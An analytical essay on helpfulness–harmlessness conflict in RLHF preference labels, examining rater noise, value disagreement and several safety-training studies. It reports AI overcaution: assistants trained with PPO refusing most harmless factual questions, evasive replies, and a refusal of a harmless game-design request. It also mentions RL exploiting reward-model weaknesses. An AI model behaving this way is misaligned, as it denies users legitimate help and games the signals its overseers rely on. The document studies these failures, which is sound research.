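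Suleymanov and colleagues likewise concluded that the PKU-SafeRLHF labels they changed were not random noise. Most were for borderline replies that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm, and the researchers' rules were stricter about such replies.

Much of the random error is probably in pairs where neither reply is clearly better. BeaverTails had no ordinary option for a tie. Annotators who found two replies completely equal could add a note or mark their ranking as very uncertain, but according to the guide this should be very rare.

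The agreement figures also fit the extreme case from the previous section, in which 22% of pairs have an obvious answer and annotators choose at random for the rest. If that were true of both criteria, random choices would create conflicts in 39% of all pairs. To reach the recorded 54%, the two goals would also have to conflict in about two-thirds of the obvious pairs. More than 70% of the recorded conflicts would then be due to random choices.

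The accuracy of Ji and colleagues' preference models is evidence against this extreme. If annotators chose at random for 78% of pairs, no model could correctly predict more than about 61% of new labels. Their helpfulness model correctly predicted 78.13% of held-out labels, and their harmlessness model 74.37%.

These results are surprisingly good, because agreement rates as low as those in the larger release would limit any model to about 75% accuracy on helpfulness and 73% on harmlessness. But the models used the smaller release, whose annotators may have been more consistent. The test may also have been too easy. If the training data show that an annotator ranked reply A above B and B above C, a model can infer that she ranked A above C. If the researchers split the data by pair instead of by prompt, the comparison of A and C could appear in the test set and inflate the model's accuracy.

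Collecting more votes on each pair would help show what kind of noise the labels contain. If mistakes are independent, a majority vote corrects many of them, and the recorded rate moves towards the true one. If annotators are choosing at random, the majority vote is also random, however many votes are collected.

| Assumption | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conflict rate of 20%, independent mistakes | 43% | 37% | 32% |
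| True conflict rate of 66%, independent mistakes | 54% | 57% | 60% |
| Obvious answers on 22% of pairs, coin tosses on the rest | 54% | 54% | 54% |

### Raters without a settled preference

A rater can only make a mistake about her preference if she has one. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often give ratings without having any preference, and they divide ratings into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to say something.
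- A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out to her.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who misunderstood it or didn't read the reply.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, though she may not have fully made up her mind.

The researchers looked for examples in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In 44 cases, the same person had scored identical replies at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's ordinary answer to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so these figures can't show how common each type is overall. They also had to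 judge whether anyone could reasonably have a preference about a given reply.

They then examined harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for much the same thing in different words. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Across the three pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The figure was 24.2% for the reactor request and 5.0% for a harmless question about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

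Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues identified inconsistent raters indirectly. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments all three agreed on. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of her scores. They divided this by the variance they would expect from the same number of her scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means her scores within a theme varied about as much as her scores in general. They split the raters at the median ratio and called the upper half inconsistent.

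A careful rater can look inconsistent when consistency is measured by how much their scores vary within a theme. Suppose one prompt asks when a child is old enough to stay home alone and another asks how to win a child's trust in secret. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 for harm has noticed an important difference. A rater who gives both 90 because they mention children has lower variance and may look more consistent. This matters for PluriHarms because it deliberately includes prompts at different levels of harm.

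Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent raters, and for 11 (7.3%) when they used only the less consistent ones. Only the sum, 28 prompts or 18.7%, is close to the reported figure, and they don't explain how they got 18.6%. The 11.3% seems to be the better estimate of how many labels change when inconsistent raters are removed.

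They also say that filtering shifted the average rating by 13.2 points, but in the appendix this is the gap between the two halves of the raters. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points.

Even the smaller figures need to be compared with the effect of removing a random half of the raters, which would also change some labels. PluriHarms contains mostly borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the majority, so filtering would probably change fewer labels on a more ordinary set of prompts.

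The direction of the shift may matter more. The more consistent raters gave higher harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score. If inconsistent raters mostly miss harm and rarely imagine it, their mistakes won't cancel out as the noise formula assumes. But part of the correlation may come from the scale, since someone who scores every serious prompt near 100 has little room to vary. The raters also judged only prompts, so the study can't show how filtering would change the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

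### Disagreement about values

Li, Mire and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise, because people with different values can reasonably disagree about harm. Agreement rates can't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from different values. Suppose 75% of raters always find reply A more helpful and 25% always find reply B more helpful. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. An error rate of 25% would produce the same figure, but in this case there are no errors to correct. If the harmlessness labels also contain no errors, every recorded conflict is one that a rater really saw.

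In PluriHarms, traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The rest isn't necessarily noise, because most of the variation was between prompts, and two people with the same education and politics can have different values. Li, Mire and colleagues also found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of those raters' judgments. Pure noise would be unpredictable, so the raters must have had some stable tendencies, though one of these could simply be a habit of giving high scores.

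Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment suggests that noise still causes much of the disagreement. When the same person rated in two formats, the two preferences matched 60% of the time, barely more often than the preferences of two people using the same format. If stable values caused most of the disagreement, people should have agreed with themselves much more often. The change of format may have lowered the 60% figure, though.

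A majority vote usually brings labels closer to the truth when raters disagree because of random mistakes, but when they disagree because they have different values, it can create a conflict that most of them don't see. Suppose one rater prefers reply A on both helpfulness and harmlessness, another prefers B on both, and a third finds A more helpful and B less harmful. The majority labels mark A as more helpful and B as less harmful, although only the third rater saw a conflict.

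## What remains of the conflict when the protocol is changed

Several teams have changed one of the disputed design choices and then trained an assistant on the new labels. Nearly all of them also changed something else, such as the training method, the replies or the instructions to the people who graded the assistant. If the new assistant is both more helpful and more harmless, any of these changes could be the reason.

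### One combined label or two separate ones

In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers labelled the same replies either by judging helpfulness and safety separately or by giving one overall preference. Workers agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness choices and 66.53% of the safety choices, but on only 61.65% of the overall choices. Researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

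The researchers conclude that asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately keeps raters from being confused by the tension between them. That is reasonable, but the lower agreement on the combined question is also some evidence that the tension exists. If the more helpful reply were always the safer one, raters making an overall choice would have no trade-off to weigh, and they should agree with each other about as often as they do on either question alone.

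A rough calculation shows how much conflict could produce the drop. Suppose workers agree 67.8% of the time, the average of the two separate figures, when both criteria favour the same reply. Suppose they agree only 50% of the time when the criteria conflict, because half of them put safety first and half put helpfulness first. If c is the share of conflicting pairs, then

$$0.678(1-c) + 0.5c = 0.6165$$

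and c is about a third. The true share would be smaller if the combined question was simply unclear, and larger if most workers resolved conflicts in the same way.

The team also trained an assistant on the combined labels with ordinary reinforcement learning. It became notably more helpful than the starting model, Alpaca-7B, but gained much less harmlessness than the assistant trained on separate labels. However, the assistant with separate labels also had safety labels and a training method that adjusted the weight on harm, as in the BeaverTails comparison of separate and composite rankings. The two comparisons also aren't independent evidence. Both papers report accuracies of exactly 78.13% for the first helpfulness model and 95.62% for telling safe replies from unsafe ones, so they probably describe the same models.

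*Safe RLHF* also reports an experiment that kept the separate labels but fixed the weight on harm at one of seven values, from 0.01 to 100, which helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the training method. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than the method that adjusted the weight during training, so some of the advantage came from the training method. Every pair in the data had both labels, so separate collection can't have caused the clear trade-off in this experiment.

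Over three rounds of the full procedure, the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's ratings from human judges rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. These gains don't rule out a conflict, because a weak assistant can improve on both qualities before it reaches the point where improving one worsens the other. The replies and prompts also changed between rounds, since each new version of the model wrote fresh replies and researchers added prompts on which earlier versions had failed.

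For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had annotators label the same response pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained three small models on each kind of label and measured how often each trained model beat its untrained version.

| Model | Helpfulness, combined label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, combined label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
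| Alpaca-7B | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2-7B | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3-8B | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels gave better results than combined labels in all six comparisons, by an average of about five points on helpfulness and four on harmlessness. But the models with separate labels were also trained with the method that adjusts the weight on harm, instead of the ordinary RLHF used with combined labels. Ji and colleagues credit both the labels and the method.

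Models trained on the combined labels also beat the corresponding models trained on BeaverTails' separate labels on every measure, even though the BeaverTails models were trained with a more elaborate method. Better prompts, replies or annotation apparently mattered more than whether raters answered one question or two.

Ji and colleagues also compared BeaverTails with the HH dataset, but other parts of the procedure differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate collection. An assistant trained on the HH data beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness 64.9% of the time and on harmlessness 66.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% and 82.6% for the one trained on BeaverTails. The HH-trained assistant often declined to answer or gave too little detail. However, it learned from multi-turn conversations with different replies, and its training used a fixed weight. A fairer comparison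 would use a fixed weight for both datasets.

### Why unsafe replies did not score as more helpful

Ji and colleagues found no correlation between helpfulness scores and safety in BeaverTails. This counts against the idea that dangerous replies are generally more useful, even when "useful" means doing what the user asked.

The low quality of the unsafe replies may help explain the result. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop, Alpaca-7B suggested planning carefully, distracting the staff and wearing clothes that don't attract attention. This advice is unsafe because it encourages theft, but most thieves could have thought of it themselves, so a safe reply doesn't have to be very good to be as helpful. A more capable model could give much better advice, so the same prompts might then produce more conflict.

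The result could also hide a conflict, because it combines replies to different prompts. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so scores for one kind of request can all be higher than scores for another. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of replies to two kinds of request, with these helpfulness scores:

| Kind of request | Share of replies that are unsafe | Score of a safe reply | Score of an unsafe reply |
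|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a crime | 75% | 0 | 2 |
| A rude question | 25% | 4 | 6 |

For either kind of request, the unsafe reply scores two points higher, so every pair with one safe and one unsafe reply conflicts. But the average score is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 for the unsafe replies and 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 4 = 3 for the safe ones, so the overall correlation is zero.

Nobody knows whether the BeaverTails scores follow this pattern. Comparing the scores of safe and unsafe replies prompt by prompt would show whether they do, and which requests have the largest gaps.

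### Graders who penalise evasion

Anthropic changed the instructions for its graders after its first assistant became too evasive. It had originally told graders who compared finished assistants to choose the more harmless reply. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, it added that if two replies were equally harmless, graders should choose one that explained its objections over one that dodged the question.

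The new instruction seems to have changed the measured trade-off considerably. The researchers compared an assistant trained only on helpfulness labels with one also trained on harmlessness labels from the earlier period. The two were much closer in harmlessness than similar assistants had been in the earlier study. The researchers think the new instruction raised the harmlessness score of the helpfulness-only assistant and lowered that of the other. The、score of the assistant trained on both kinds of label also fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive.

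If they are right, part of the earlier gap in harmlessness came from rewarding replies that said almost nothing. The comparison is confounded, though, because the graders now came from a different company, Surge AI, and the underlying language models had improved. The new instruction also lets helpfulness affect the harmlessness score a little. It is meant to apply only when two replies are equally harmless, but a grader who dislikes evasion might choose a frank reply that is slightly more harmful.

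Anthropic also developed a way to produce harmlessness labels without human raters. It started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and had it answer red-team prompts. The assistant then criticised each answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers, had it produce pairs of replies, and asked a language model which reply in each pair was less harmful. They trained the final assistant on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

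The resulting assistants were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels alone, and they were almost never evasive. This fits the view that better replies and instructions can reduce the trade-off. But the procedure changed the labeller, the criterion and the candidate pool at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

Some of the trade-off remained. When the researchers scored the rewritten answers with preference models trained on human labels, harmlessness rose with each revision and helpfulness fell. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The original answer names an app, while the revision leaves out that help and says that hacking is an invasion of privacy and may be illegal. The helpfulness scores are a little uncertain because the helpfulness model was trained mostly on ordinary requests.

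A different measure of harmfulness doesn't require deciding how to treat evasion. The researchers trained a model to predict how red-teamers would rate their own success, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to replies to 64 held-out prompts. Training an assistant only to be helpful made it more harmful on this measure. Graders weren't comparing its replies with evasive ones, so the new instruction can't explain the change.

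### Rewards for being helpful within a safety limit

OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gives each reply a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can be helpful *directly*, by doing what the user asked, or *indirectly*, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something that serves the user's underlying goals. The table uses invented scores to show how the reward might work for the would-be bank robber.

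| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working robbery plan | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague advice that partly helps the robber | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A refusal with advice about debt | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The plan gets no reward, however useful it is, and the debt advice gets a much higher reward than a bare refusal. Training can therefore still improve an assistant that has learned to refuse. But the two goals can still conflict. If the debt advice had a helpfulness score of only 0.3, the vague advice would get the higher reward despite being less safe.

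OpenAI's comparison is better controlled than most, but the two kinds of safety training it compares differ in several of the disputed choices at once. The new training uses a broader meaning of "helpful", assesses safety by the content of the reply instead of the apparent intent of the request, and starts from examples that include partial answers and refusals with alternatives. It also scores replies one at a time, so the experiment is better evidence of what developers reward than of how human raters label pairs.

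OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking instructions for something illegal to whether the reply would make the harmful act materially easier. A general account of how car thieves work is now acceptable. This removes some conflicts by changing what counts as harmful. The change may be sensible, but it doesn't show that the old labels were wrong under the old policy.

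Because OpenAI scored helpfulness only for safe replies, its results could also miss a small drop in overall helpfulness. Suppose graders score helpfulness from 1 to 4 on ten requests that could have good or bad uses. A refusal-trained model answers four requests dangerously, scoring 4 on each, and refuses the other six, scoring 1 on each. The new model gives safe partial answers to all ten, scoring 2 on each. Average helpfulness among safe replies, the published measure, rises from 1 to 2. Among all replies, it falls from 2.2 to 2, so the new model is safer but slightly less helpful.

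This problem should be small for clearly harmless requests, since nearly all replies to them are safe. The new model's gain in helpfulness on these requests is the paper's strongest evidence that refusal training had unnecessarily reduced helpfulness.

One of OpenAI's examples shows both an avoidable failure and a real conflict. A user asks for the exact electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. An older model, o3, answered one wording of the request in full and refused another that asked for the same information. This inconsistency didn't improve safety. GPT-5, which had the new training, declined to give the figures but pointed to professional safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. This may help a professional who runs firework displays, but he still doesn't have the figures he asked for.

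*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research in the same direction, which trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the set of refused requests the same and tries to make the refusals more constructive. This can help a user whose request the model is right to refuse, but it doesn't help someone whose innocent question the model wrongly refuses.

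### The same labels with different training

If two training methods produce very different amounts of over-refusal from the same labels, the labels can't fully explain the over-refusal. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* makes this comparison using the PKU-SafeRLHF labels.

The researchers trained four copies of a model with DPO. One learned to favour the more helpful replies and another learned the reverse, from the same pairs with the labels swapped. The other two did the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the parameters of the unhelpful copy from those of the helpful one gives a helpfulness direction, φ_help, and a similar subtraction gives a harmlessness direction, φ_harm. The final assistant adds both to the starting model:

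$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

The η values control how far to move in each direction. The similarity between the two directions, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), was 0.382 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.396 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.339 for Mistral-7B. One would expect a negative number if the two goals were opposed on most pairs.

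The similarity can be positive even when many pairs have conflicting labels. At the start of DPO training, each pair pushes the parameters one way if the label favours reply A and the opposite way if it favours reply B. If the pushes from different pairs were equally strong and unrelated to each other, the similarity would be roughly the share of pairs on which the two labels agree minus the share c on which they conflict, or 1 − 2c. The reported values would then imply that 30% to 33% of pairs conflict. In practice, pushes from different pairs overlap a good deal, so this is only a rough estimate.

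How visible the trade-off was also depended on the range of η values tested. With values from −1 to 1, helpfulness and harmlessness could improve together with little sign of a trade-off. But negative values make the model deliberately unhelpful or harmful, so much of this range covers poor assistants that could improve on both. Mild trade-offs appeared with values from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, where moving further towards either quality didn't reliably improve the other.

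The researchers then repeated the procedure with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, in place of DPO. GPT-4o rated how fully each assistant refused 817 harmless factual questions, from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal). The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Model | Average refusal, DPO | Average refusal, PPO | Helpfulness score, DPO | Helpfulness score, PPO |
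|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.164 | 0.707 | 1.385 | 1.888 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.101 | 0.698 | 2.003 | 2.474 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.263 | 0.825 | 1.342 | 0.317 |

Changing the training method made the assistants refuse most of the harmless questions, even though the preference dataset stayed the same. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning made the assistants too cautious by exploiting weaknesses in the reward models. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor labels explain most over-refusal, though better labels might have produced reward models that were harder to exploit.

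For the two Llama models, the helpfulness score rose even though the assistants refused far more harmless questions. The reward model was trained mostly on risky prompts, so it may have scored these refusals as more helpful than they were. Studies that grade with such a model can report gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness while missing a serious loss on ordinary requests. *Safe RLHF* also used human judges, but drew its test prompts largely from safety categories and red-teaming. When the preference-vector team applied the *Safe RLHF* method to Llama-3.1-8B, the average refusal rate on harmless questions was 0.212.

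The study also compared combined and separate labels using DPO for both, which makes the comparison somewhat cleaner. The combined label favored the more helpful reply if both were safe and the less harmful one otherwise. Training Llama-3.1-8B on this label gave scores of 0.718 for helpfulness and −0.445 for harmlessness. Training separately on the original labels and adding the two resulting changes to the model gave 1.454 and 1.265. Adding two changes also moves the model further from where it started, so the gain might come partly from the amount of training.

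Some odd refusals remained even with separate labels and a mild measured trade-off. One prompt asked how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store. The assistant with only the harmlessness direction still offered some ideas for the game. The one with both directions objected to any game involving cruel behaviour, even if the cruelty was simulated. An answer about the game would have helped the designer and endangered nobody, so the refusal was a mistake rather than a conflict between the goals.

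### Requests that still conflict

Across these projects, the labels still conflict when the harmful part of a request is what the user wants. In *Safe RLHF*, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The reply that follows the instruction more fully is labelled more helpful, and the refusal that mentions the legal risks is labelled safer. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately makes these labels easier to give, but they still favour different replies.

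The same is true of the wifi hack, the robbery plan and the senator's home address. A single overall preference, or a reward that scores the dangerous reply zero, determines which reply ranks higher, but it doesn't give the user a substitute for what they wanted.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also still conflict when a request has both innocent and dangerous uses and the assistant can't check who is asking. A partial answer reduces the firework professional's loss, but how much depends on how far he can get without the exact figures.

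A user's stated intentions can widen the conflict. Under OpenAI's policy, a user who says he wants to blow up a building gets a polite refusal even if he asks only for general information that the policy otherwise allows. The information may be useful to him and add very little danger by itself, but few raters would want the assistant to keep helping him.
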